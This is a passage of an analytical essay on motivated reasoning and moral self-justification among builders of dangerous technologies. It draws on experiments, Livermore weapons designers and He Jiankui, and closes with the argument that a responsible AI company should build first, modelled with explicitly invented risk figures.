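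*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concluded from this line of work that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. One of their experiments varied when people learned which side they were on. The gap between the two sides was much smaller when people found out only after reading the case materials, which suggests that much of the bias enters during the reading.

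Competitive debaters may take their task more seriously than students in a mock lawsuit do, and they have more practice than almost anyone at seeing both sides. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, ran field experiments at international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their assigned side, and grew more confident that it was the stronger one. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. They also persisted when the reward for accurate answers was raised tenfold, so the debaters weren't just saying what suited them.

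If an hour's debate on a random topic can have this effect, several years of explaining one's employer to relatives and job candidates could presumably have a larger one, though nobody has measured it.

### Not looking, and thinking the worst of others

A person can also protect a comfortable conclusion by not finding out whether it is true. Dana, Weber and Kuang published the standard experiment in 2007, and *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes and repeats it. Participants choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. When people saw all the amounts, 27% took the $6.

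In the second version, the stranger's payments might be reversed, so that taking $6 would give the stranger $5 and taking $5 would give them $1. Participants could find out by clicking a button, free of charge, but many chose not to. Among participants who in fact faced the same payments as in the first version, 63% took the $6.

The excuse is better than it looks, because if the two arrangements are equally likely, the stranger gets $3 on average whichever option the participant picks. A participant who doesn't click can therefore take the extra dollar and truthfully say that, as far as they know, it does no harm. Half the time, clicking would remove that excuse by showing that taking the dollar leaves the stranger with less.

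The original comparison had 35 participants. Ahumada and colleagues repeated it with 213, replaced the stranger with a local children's hospital, and had the same people make both kinds of choice. The share taking $6 rose from 17% to 55%, almost the same increase as in the original. For an AI company, the equivalent of the button might be a serious estimate of what would happen if it stopped. A company that never commissions one can keep saying truthfully that, for all it knows, stopping would achieve nothing.

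The same team repeated an experiment by Di Tella and colleagues that comes closer to beliefs about rivals. Two people start with ten tokens each. One of them, the allocator, can take some of the other's tokens, up to a limit randomly set at two or eight. The partner can accept a private $5 payment that makes everybody's tokens worth less. The partner doesn't know the limit, so the allocator can't infer from it whether the partner is corrupt. But allocators who could take up to eight tokens had more to gain from thinking badly of their partner, and in the original experiment they were 32.5 percentage points more likely than those limited to two to think the partner had accepted the payment.

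When the experiment was repeated, the difference shrank to 22.5 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference in allocators' estimates of how many partners in the room were corrupt fell from 15 points to 3, which could easily be chance. Ahumada and colleagues suggest that people may distort their beliefs only as far as they need to. An allocator needs to think ill of only one partner. Similarly, someone who wants a reason to keep building AI can think well of most of the industry, as long as they consider one competitor reckless.

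Ahumada and colleagues found that participants who used one kind of excuse were no more likely to use another. So a researcher who is scrupulously honest about experimental data could still be fooling themselves about a competitor.

### The bankers who bought houses

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked for self-deception among people with careers at stake. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled mortgages into bonds and sold them, a practice called securitisation. A popular explanation of the crash is that the people doing this knew the bonds were bad and sold them anyway for the bonuses. If so, they should have been careful with their own money. Cheng, Raina and Xiong used public records to trace the homes bought and sold by 400 mid-level securitisation managers and, for comparison, by 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers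 who didn't specialise in property.

On average, the managers neither sold before house prices fell nor held back from buying, and some groups bought especially aggressively in the boom years. This suggests that they probably believed in the housing market, or at least had no private doubts strong enough to act on. In the terms used earlier, it is evidence against giving in and for either bent reasoning or an honest mistake.

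This method of inferring beliefs from personal financial decisions would be hard to apply to AI researchers. A banker who doubts the housing market can sell their house, but a researcher who doubts that AI will go well can't move away from the danger. Researchers' savings are also a poor guide to their beliefs, since AI company shares might do very well right up to a catastrophe.

### Could they simply have started with different beliefs?

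In the 1970s several psychologists objected that none of this required any motive. People reasonably judge new evidence by what they already believe. If a bathroom scale shows 400 kilograms, it is sensible to conclude that the scale is broken. Smokers who doubt a report on the dangers of smoking may want it to be false, or they may smoke because they already thought it fairly safe, and doubt the report for the same reason.

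The objection applies fully to AI companies. Suppose two engineers read a report that a rival is far behind. Both think such a report is three times as likely if the rival is far behind as if it is close. The first engineer was 90% sure that the rival was close and is now 75% sure. The second goes from 50% to 25%. Both have updated as probability theory requires, yet they still disagree about whether there is a race. If people who thought the rival was close were more likely to join the company, its staff will be more likely than outsiders to believe there is a race, even if wishful thinking affected nobody's reasoning. Colleagues who reinforce each other's beliefs would widen the difference (see the section on organisations).

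Kunda answered with experiments that tried to hold prior beliefs constant. In one of hers, people read an article claiming that caffeine was a serious health risk for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while among men consumption made no difference. Men and women presumably start with similar beliefs about caffeine, but only the women had a reason to want the article to be wrong. She also cited a 1978 experiment in which people who had acted against their own views did not then change those views if they had taken a tranquilliser, which shouldn't remove an effect that comes from prior beliefs.

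She concluded that explanations without motives could no longer account for every self-serving bias, but called her account of how the bias works "by no means ironclad". Her caution was justified. Ahumada and colleagues mention an attempt to repeat 18 economics experiments from leading journals, in which about two-thirds of the results held up, with smaller effects. The older psychology experiments warrant at least as much skepticism.

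Assigning people to sides at random answers the objection better, because the people on each side then begin with the same beliefs on average. The legal dispute, the debating competitions, the experiment with the corrupt partners and the hidden-payment experiment all did this, although the last measured what people choose to know and do, not what they come to believe. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the return-to-work survey, since the workers didn't pick their dates. It applies fully to the study of bankers, because nobody assigned them to securitisation, and people who were optimistic about house prices may have been drawn to the business. That study is good evidence that the managers were sincere, but weak evidence about why they believed what they did.

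Even when debaters are assigned sides by lot, the effect might come from rehearsing arguments rather than from wanting the motion to be true. Debaters who have just spent their preparation time collecting arguments for a motion will have more of those arguments in mind and might be swayed by them. The experiment with the corrupt partners is less open to this explanation, since allocators had no speech to prepare, but it is also the one whose results shrank. Inside an AI company, desire and rehearsal go together anyway, because the people who want the work to be right are the ones who keep having to defend it.

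No one has run any of these designs on people who build AI, and no company will assign its staff at random. But some of the relevant beliefs can be tested as forecasts. Employees could write down when they expect each rival to match their company's best model, and an outsider could check their answers a year later. Honest mistakes should fall in both directions, with some forecasts too early and others too late. If the wish to keep building has biased the forecasts, rivals should consistently catch up later than predicted, and the employees with the most to lose by stopping should make the largest errors.

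## The wish to see oneself as responsible

Few people who build a dangerous technology want to think they are reckless, and many would like to be more careful than their peers. When people or organisations see themselves as careful and well-meaning, they are often more cautious, but this responsible self-image can also make a risk easier to take. People may feel that earlier good behaviour has earned them some leeway, go wrong by steps too small to notice, or describe their work in a way that makes it seem harmless.

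### Good deeds as permission

Moral licensing is the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as if the good act had earned permission. In a classic experiment published by the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001, students picked the best applicant for a job from a list on which the strongest candidate was black. Those students were then more willing than others to say that a job in a police force with a racist reputation would suit a white person better. They apparently worried less about seeming prejudiced because they had just shown that they weren't.

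Later attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results, and several large ones found no effect. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants to test whether being watched matters. Published experiments showed a much larger effect than unpublished ones, a sign that journals had favoured positive results. After correcting for this, they estimated an effect of 0.51 standard deviations when participants knew others could see their choices, and −0.01 when nobody could. An effect of 0.51 means that a typical person who has just done a good deed behaves worse than about 70% of people who haven't.

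The estimate for observed participants comes from only 11 results with 546 participants, and its margin of error reaches zero. Experiments with an observer may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The evidence that licensing disappears in private is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the data are about nine times as likely if there is no licensing effect in private as if there is one, but the figure in the detailed results is just under three.

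If the pattern holds, it supports Rotella and colleagues' suggestion that licensing is mostly about reputation. Someone who has already convinced an audience of their decency can behave a little worse without the audience changing its mind. People tend to think of licensing as private, with the memory of their good deeds making them feel entitled to behave worse later, but that should happen just as much when nobody is looking. Rotella and colleagues consider the evidence about self-image inconclusive, since few experiments tested it directly.

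There is little evidence that an engineer who spends the morning on safety research will feel free to cut corners alone in the afternoon. There is more evidence that people known for being careful behave less carefully in front of those who trust them. Applying this to a whole company is a guess, because the experiments involved small acts, mostly among strangers. But a company known for caution might well meet fewer objections to a risky release than a rival with a bad reputation.

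### Cheating within limits

Another theory does put private conscience at the centre. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely argued that people cheat for gain only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, which they called self-concept maintenance. In their best-known experiment, participants tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, then solved number puzzles and reported their own scores for money. Among those who could cheat, people who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed an average of 1.45 fewer correct answers than people who had tried to recall books, apparently because the reminder made it harder to cheat and still feel honest.

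In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published the results of 25 laboratories' attempts to repeat the experiment. In their main analysis, which covered 4,674 people at 19 of the laboratories, those who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 *more* correct answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That removes the most famous evidence for the theory, and much of the reason to think that reminding people of their values keeps them honest. There is better evidence that most people cheat less than they could. In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 experiments and found that people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have made by lying. They concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. On that account, conscience limits what people do, but nobody has shown that it is flexible in quite the way Mazar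 and her colleagues proposed.

### One acceptable step after another

Arthur Andersen, once one of the largest accounting firms in the world, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays them and can replace them. By 1999 the big accounting firms were also making 70% of their profits from consulting and other non-audit work, often for the companies they audited. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, thought that most of the auditors were probably sincere, rather than knowingly selling their approval, and called the process that misled them moral seduction.

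They imagined an auditor whose client uses an accounting practice that barely complies with the rules. In the first year, the auditor lets it pass. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor doesn't object because that would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting two years of mistakes, and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are both covering up the violations.

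A responsible self-image makes this trap worse. An auditor who takes pride in their judgement has more to lose by admitting that last year's decision was wrong than one who doesn't mind being thought careless, and they have more to lose with each further step.

The four-year story is a hypothesis. Moore and colleagues did not follow a real auditor through those stages, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether consulting fees bias audits at all. The claim about sincerity has better evidence. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which people's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, so they seem to have believed what they said. A representative of the accounting profession may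 well have been sincere, then, when he assured regulators in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being."

Small steps can add up to a large one even when there is no mistake to cover up. Suppose a safety reviewer objects only to a release that is more than 20% riskier than the last one. If each release is 15% riskier than the one before, the reviewer never objects, but the risk doubles after five releases (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01) and quadruples after ten. A reviewer who compared each release with the original would have objected to the second release.

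Having to answer to somebody doesn't necessarily help. When people must justify themselves to an audience whose opinion they know, they tend to look for reasons to agree with it. An auditor answers mainly to the client and the partners, who both want the account to continue. Moore and colleagues report that people reason more self-critically when they answer to an audience whose expertise they respect and whose views they can't guess.

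### Finding another name for it

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, thought that people usually refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. But someone who wants to do harm can keep their standards if they see the act as one those standards don't cover. Bandura called this moral disengagement and listed eight ways of doing it. People can cite a noble purpose, give the act a bland name or compare it with something worse. They can say that they followed orders, or that everyone shared in the decision. They can play down the harm. They can think of the victims as less than human, or blame them for what happens.

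In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues had students set the strength of electric shocks for groups of people who made poor decisions. Nobody received the shocks. The students chose stronger ones after overhearing someone call the group animalistic and rotten, and when the shock would be the average of several students' choices, so that none of them was solely responsible. This is good evidence for two of the eight ways, though the experiment is half a century old. In 2005 Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo reported that staff who carried out executions in American prisons endorsed such justifications more than their colleagues did. The staff may have learned to think that way on the job, or they may have thought that way before they took it.

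A more basic difficulty is that the theory provides no way to distinguish an excuse from a good reason. A surgeon who says "incision" and thinks about the patient's recovery is also using a bland word and focusing on a noble purpose, but nobody would call that disengagement. Before we can say that someone has explained away a wrong, we have to show that the act was wrong, and psychology can't do that.

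### The weapons designers at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson began as a campaigner against nuclear weapons. He told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that he was once sent to a high school to debate a bomb designer from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and was shocked to find that he liked the man. In 1987 he moved to Livermore to study the laboratory's employees. He shared houses with them, went to their churches and joined their baseball and basketball teams. He taped more than 100 interviews, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed* (2002).

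In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, a talk about his research, Gusterson recalled that more of the scientists were liberal than conservative, though he had expected right-wing Republicans, and that some had protested against the Vietnam War. When he asked why they had taken the job, they talked about lasers, supercomputers, teamwork and not having to wear a tie, rather than any long-held wish to design nuclear weapons.

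Many nuclear weapons scientists had come to think of their job as the ethical choice. One, a former Vietnam protester, had left graduate school when physics jobs were scarce. He reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by deterring war. Another said he could never work on conventional weapons because it would be immoral. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson told the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in an interview that he was struck that this man felt "morally cleaner" designing bombs that could wipe out a city than he would have felt making napalm.

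These answers fit Bandura's list well, since they contain a noble purpose, a comparison with something worse and a firm belief that the harm will never happen. But if deterrence works, they are also roughly correct. In *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (1989), Paul Brown, who worked at Livermore, defended the work and objected to critics who, in the words of the political scientist Joseph Nye, diagnose their opponents with "the disease of nuclearism" instead of answering their arguments. That objection is fair, but Brown's evidence for deterrence is weaker. He pointed out that the superpowers had avoided a major war for 43 years, but luck could also explain that.

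Something else the designers said is harder to defend. Over and over, they told Gusterson he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about the ethics of their work and their colleagues didn't. They can't all have been exceptions. Gusterson concluded that people did think about ethics, but that the laboratory gave them nowhere to do it together. A designer in that position can feel like the conscience of the place without ever having to try the argument out on a colleague. (By 1989 some of Brown's colleagues were meeting local clergy to discuss deterrence, so not everybody kept quiet.)

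Brown wrote that the demonstrators at the gates made him and his colleagues consider the ethics more thoroughly, and that this strengthened their convictions.

Gusterson's method shows well how people make sense of their work, but it can't show why they chose it. Secrecy kept him out of the laboratory apart from the cafeteria, so he heard scientists talk about their work but didn't see them do it. The first designer he met gave him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others, and people who are comfortable with their jobs may be more willing to talk. Above all, he met them after they had joined, so his interviews can't establish whether the former protester took the job because he believed in deterrence or came to believe in it later because he needed the work.

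Gusterson himself thought the laboratory changed people. In a passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, he wrote that it "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". His own experience is some of the best evidence for this. He arrived with bad dreams about nuclear war and, as he told Dreifus, absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb until the dreams stopped. He is only one person, but we know how he felt beforehand, and he had no bomb designer's salary to justify.

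### He Jiankui's five principles

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, to make them resistant to the virus. The embryos had no disease, and although their father had HIV, fertility clinics already had safe ways to prevent a father from passing it on.

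At almost the same time, He Jiankui and his team published five ethical principles for this kind of work in *The CRISPR Journal*, including that it should be "only for serious disease, not vanity". According to The Hastings Center's *He Jiankui's Genetic Misadventure, Part 3*, he had previously described the main risks of editing embryos, including unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA and harm to future generations, and concluded that making gene-edited humans was "irresponsible".

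He Jiankui also told a scientific summit in Hong Kong that he had followed guidelines from a panel of the US National Academies. The Center for Genetics and Society's *For Rules on Creating 'CRISPR babies' from Edited Embryos* (2019) explains that the panel had listed conditions under which embryo editing might go ahead if society agreed to it. One was to edit only genes "convincingly demonstrated" to cause the disease being targeted. The ordinary CCR5 gene he edited is not a defect, and nearly everyone has it. He said he had met every condition, but he had made that judgment himself.

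The journal retracted the principles because he had failed to disclose conflicts of interest, Futurism reported. An article on BMJ Blogs says he owned, or held large stakes in, at least seven gene companies. The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences' *Gene-edited babies* (2018) said his work broke national rules dating back to 2003. At the end of 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and the authorities banned him from reproductive work and further research in gene editing, according to Zhai (2023). He has not acted repentant, and by 2024 he would give interviews only to journalists who introduced him as a "CRISPR pioneer" or "gene editing pioneer", according to another article on BMJ Blogs.

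Writing the principles did not stop him from running the experiment. He may have deceived himself, or he may have published them as cover. Chinese investigators said he had forged ethical approval documents, which together with the undisclosed shareholdings suggests he knew others would object. But the principles were a strange choice of cover, since anyone could compare them with the experiment and see that it broke them.

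### When responsibility makes people refuse

A conscience can lead people to stop building a dangerous technology, as well as to make excuses for continuing. A purely selfish builder, like the one in Grace's example, needs no excuses and has no reason to stop. When people give up a career to protect strangers, it is usually because they couldn't go on and still respect themselves.

Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer combined 111 studies in 2016 and found that people who consider morality central to who they are behave somewhat better. The correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of past moral behavior*, found that one good act can also lead to another. In experiments where researchers asked people for a small favour and then a larger one for a good cause, agreeing to the first made people more likely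 to help again, by 0.44 standard deviations. This is close to the size of the licensing effect when people are observed, but in the opposite direction. Existing theories don't readily explain when each effect occurs.

There were refusals at the weapons laboratories too. In 1983 the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviets of cheating on a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's bomb design programme, told the *Washington Post* that the evidence did not prove it. Woodruff said the Secretary of Energy rang him at 5:30 in the morning to ask how he dared. Later, Edward Teller and a colleague gave senior officials overly optimistic reports about an X-ray laser that Woodruff's programme was developing. Woodruff wanted to write to the same officials to correct them. The laboratory's managers preferred that he didn't, and he resigned his post. Brown, who tells both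 stories, thought Woodruff was right to be concerned and had risked a very promising career.

Woodruff's sense of responsibility made him insist on honesty about the X-ray laser, but it did not stop him from supporting further research and helping to build the weapon. Livermore's analysts were in a similar position in 1982. They told a presidential commission that every proposed way of basing the MX missile was flawed, while their colleagues designed its warhead.

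Other scientists refused to do the work. Thousands of academic scientists and engineers pledged not to take money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shield American cities from nuclear missiles. American Scientist's *An Ethical Evolution* reports the historian Sarah Bridger's argument that the plan undermined the justification scientists had relied on for decades. They had told themselves that their research prevented war by making it unsurvivable. A shield might make nuclear war seem survivable, and therefore more likely. If Bridger is right, the same belief that had allowed scientists to work on nuclear weapons led some of them to refuse this project. They also had other reasons to oppose it, including a treaty that banned such defences and doubts that the shield would work. And it was easier for university scientists to turn down the money than for a Livermore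 designer to resign.

Refusals don't always come from principle. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) describes one of Gusterson's designers who crouched in terror and wet himself at an above-ground test. The experience eventually led him to stop working on weapons. Joseph Rotblat's departure from the wartime atomic bomb project is better known (see the section on when scientists went on and when they stopped). People remember such departures partly because they are rare. Moore and colleagues found it remarkable, given the pressures, that anyone blows the whistle.

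### A self-image that binds and one that excuses

Someone whose self-image restrains them and someone whose self-image excuses them may talk about responsibility in the same words, but they should differ in what their reasons rule out. A designer who believes nuclear weapons are ethical because they deter war ought to oppose any weapon that would weaken deterrence. If the designer finds that every new weapon strengthens it, the argument probably isn't guiding their decisions. Similarly, an AI researcher who works for a company because it is the most careful should have some idea of what it could do that would make them leave.

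It helps people to write down a limit before they reach it, because they can later compare their conduct with that limit and not just with what they accepted last year. They may still change the limit for good reasons, such as new evidence, but then they have to notice that they are changing it. AI companies try to do this on a larger scale by publishing safety commitments.

Another revealing sign is whether people treat their past care as a promise to keep or as a reason for others to trust them with more risk. The licensing experiments suggest watching for the second in public, where a good reputation can influence others. In private, the better test is whether someone keeps to a limit when nobody would catch them breaking it, though outsiders will rarely find out.

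A person who has never broken their own rules may never have had a reason to, so a clean record is the strongest evidence of responsibility when following the rules meant giving up something important. Someone else also has to judge whether the person followed the rules, a check that was missing in He Jiankui's case. That judge needs the power to enforce the decision. Arthur Andersen had an internal group responsible for holding its auditors to the highest standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on the Enron account.

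## The argument that a responsible actor should build it first

The control argument is that a dangerous technology is coming anyway, so it had better come from someone responsible. This argument has at least six premises, and a person who accepts five of them can still reject the conclusion.

1. If we don't build the technology, someone else probably will.
2. A catastrophe is less likely if a careful developer leads than if a careless one does.
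3. We are careful, and will still be careful when it becomes expensive.
4. If we build, we have a decent chance of leading, or of changing how the leaders behave.
5. Our joining in won't speed up the technology or intensify the race enough to cancel those gains.
6. If building makes a catastrophe less likely, it is right to build.

The first premise is the replacement claim. If the first five premises are all true, building the technology makes the world safer. The sixth is a moral claim, and no facts about rivals can establish it.

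### The case as its defenders make it

Anthropic has often made this argument publicly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the company's description of the character it wants its models to have, says that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and that Anthropic builds it anyway as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI "is coming regardless", the company would rather have developers who care about safety among those building the most capable models than leave that work to others.

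Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company expected to need the most capable models to make AI safer. Some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will also need one to prove it. The company admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because research meant to make AI safe could bring dangerous AI sooner. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

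Anthropic also hopes to influence its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes and match its responsible practices to avoid losing staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He adds that the plan was never to rush out safe AI before someone else could build unsafe AI. He says the strategy works better when Anthropic is in the lead, but grants that being in the lead also accelerates the whole field.

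Joe Carlsmith, who co-wrote the constitution, is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where he mostly studied the risks of AI. When he left for Anthropic in November 2025, he published his reasons and granted most of what a critic might argue. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future at 10 percent or more. He thought that Anthropic might well cause the disaster or play a large part in it, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thought that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He wrote that medical and economic benefits did not justify the risk, and that the only viable justification was that someone else might build superintelligence instead.

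Amodei's case for building AI depends only partly on who would control it. He thinks that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but also because AI would do so much good and because he believes that people can build it safely. If every rival verifiably stopped, Amodei could still point to the benefits, but Carlsmith, who works for the same company, would lose his justification for building superintelligence now.

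Someone who builds only because of the circumstances should be able to say what those circumstances are. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* asks this of the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Its proposed statement would admit that the work could cause human extinction, explain why the company is doing it anyway, and name specific, verifiable observations that would make the company think hard about stopping. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That is a real condition, but it depends on what the company believes, so outsiders can't check whether it has been met.

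### The arithmetic

The five factual premises can be turned into numbers. Let q be the chance that others build the technology if a would-be entrant stays out, and d the chance of catastrophe if they do. (In earlier sections q meant the total risk after a company stops. That total is now q × d.) So

risk without entry = q × d

If the entrant joins in, it has some chance c of leading, and m is the chance of catastrophe if it does. Its arrival may also affect everyone else. Somebody may become more likely to build the technology, and the others may become more or less careful, so q and d take new values, q′ and d′:

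risk with entry = q′ × [c × m + (1 − c) × d′]

The part in square brackets is the average danger of the finished technology, weighted by each actor's chance of leading. Subtracting the first risk from the second gives the counterfactual effect of entering. The values below are invented.

| | Meaning | Without race pressure | With race pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | chance that others build it if the entrant stays out | 0.90 | 0.90 |
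| d | chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| q′ | chance that somebody builds it after entry | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| c | chance that the entrant leads | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| m | chance of catastrophe if the entrant leads | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| d′ | chance of catastrophe if others lead after entry | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | **Risk without entry** | **0.180** | **0.180** |
| | **Risk with entry** | **0.167** | **0.189** |

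In the first case, the risk with entry is 0.95 × (0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.20) = 0.167. Entry lowers the risk by 1.3 percentage points, which means about 100 million fewer expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone. In the second case, the entrant skips a few precautions to keep up, its rivals hurry because they have one more competitor, and the risk becomes 0.95 × (0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.22) = 0.189. Entry now adds about 70 million expected deaths.

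The entrant in the second case is still the safest developer by a wide margin (0.15 against 0.22). Its staff could truthfully say so, and could find outsiders who agreed, even though the company's existence made the world more dangerous. Coxon may be right that Anthropic is the more responsible of the two companies he worked for, but that only supports the claim that m is lower than d′, which is not enough to establish the control argument.

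Small changes in other people's behaviour matter a lot in this example because the others lead 70% of the time. If d′ rises from 20% to 22% and nothing else changes, the benefit of entry disappears. The same sensitivity can also help the entrant. Suppose it never leads but shames its rivals into better habits, so that d′ falls to 17%. The risk with entry is then 0.95 × 0.17 ≈ 0.16, which is lower than in either column of the table. Someone can therefore believe in Amodei's race to the top without believing that Anthropic will win.

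The replacement claim matters most for the first entrant, which needs much better evidence than the sixth that others would build the technology anyway. When q is already 0.9, an entrant can't do much harm by making the technology more likely, since it can add at most ten percentage points. Even if entry made the technology certain, the risk would be slightly lower than without entry, given the other numbers in the first column. But if q is 0.5, the risk without entry is 10%, and an entrant that raises the chance of building to 0.6 raises the risk to 10.6%.

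The formula does not include time, though time affects m and d′. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. By the same reasoning, a company that has brought those levels a year or two closer could have greatly increased it. He answers that slowing down to study alignment in 2023 would have achieved little, because it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good answer if companies like his sped up progress only while there was little to learn, but a poor one if the money and competitors that the early race attracted are also shortening the later years, when there is more to learn.

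### What nobody can measure

Of the six quantities, c is the easiest to estimate. Outsiders can compare models and track how quickly one company catches up with another, and forecasters can build a record of being right or wrong. Nobody can build such a record for d or m, because nobody has seen many worlds in which a company built superintelligence. The surveys described earlier don't help much either. The control argument depends on how the danger would differ if one company led instead of another, and the surveys covered only the danger from AI as a whole.

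People can estimate q by counting the companies and governments that are trying to build the technology, and by late 2026 there are enough of them that the replacement claim is quite plausible for any single company. But q also depends on who counts as "we". If all the American companies stayed out together, q would fall far more than if only one did.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals. It was the first AI company to publish a framework for deciding when its models had become too dangerous to continue without more protection, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique that calls the strategy "deeply flawed", still credits the company with probably improving some competitors' safety practices. This suggests that Anthropic's influence on rivals has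 pushed d′ in the right direction, but how far is unclear because a framework is easy to publish and its effect on the chance of a catastrophe is unknown. Any race pressure Anthropic added would have pushed d′ the other way, and nobody can observe the net result.

An entrant ought to know most about m, because m describes the entrant itself. But m depends on what the company will do under pressure it hasn't yet faced. In the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's explanation that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". An Anthropic employee, writing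 in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, anticipated criticism and answered that the policy had always left room to revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a responsible developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that paused could no longer do its safety research, and the result could be "a world that is less safe". The company says this situation hasn't arisen yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

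That reasoning applies the control argument to stopping instead of starting. It may be correct, but it still creates a problem for the third premise. Anyone who had put m at 12% because of the pledge to pause now has to put it higher, even if Anthropic has not become careless. If Anthropic's caution depends on its rivals' caution, m will move towards d′ when the race is close, which is when a careful leader would be most valuable.

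Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. A month may allow more safety research than one would expect if AI systems do most of it, but the company would then be relying on the systems whose safety was in doubt.

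The formula makes it easier to see what a builder has to believe, and how small a change in those beliefs would reverse the decision, but it can't settle whether to build. Someone who stays out is guessing at the same numbers and could be wrong by just as much. Whether building by mistake is as bad as staying out by mistake is a moral question.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research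 with more zeal.

Williams removed nearly all the uncertainty by stipulating that George knows someone worse would replace him. If only consequences matter, George should obviously take the job, but Williams thought a theory that makes this obvious leaves something out. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as distinct from what they fail to stop others from doing. He also saw George's opposition to these weapons as one of the commitments that make his life his own. If George must drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to the best outcome, his actions no longer come from his convictions, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

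Defenders of the control argument can answer that George's integrity does little for the victims. If the zealous chemist develops a weapon that George would have delayed, and it is used on a city, the people there might reasonably ask why George's convictions mattered more than their lives. Williams did not think that integrity should always prevail. In his other famous example, soldiers will shoot 20 prisoners unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought that Jim should probably do it. The case for acting against one's convictions seems stronger still when eight billion lives are at stake.

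But Jim can see the prisoners and knows what will happen if he refuses. George's effect on some future war is remote and small, and an AI company may not reduce the risk of catastrophe at all. Someone can't claim Jim's excuse if they can't tell whether they are saving lives or endangering them, however many lives are at stake.

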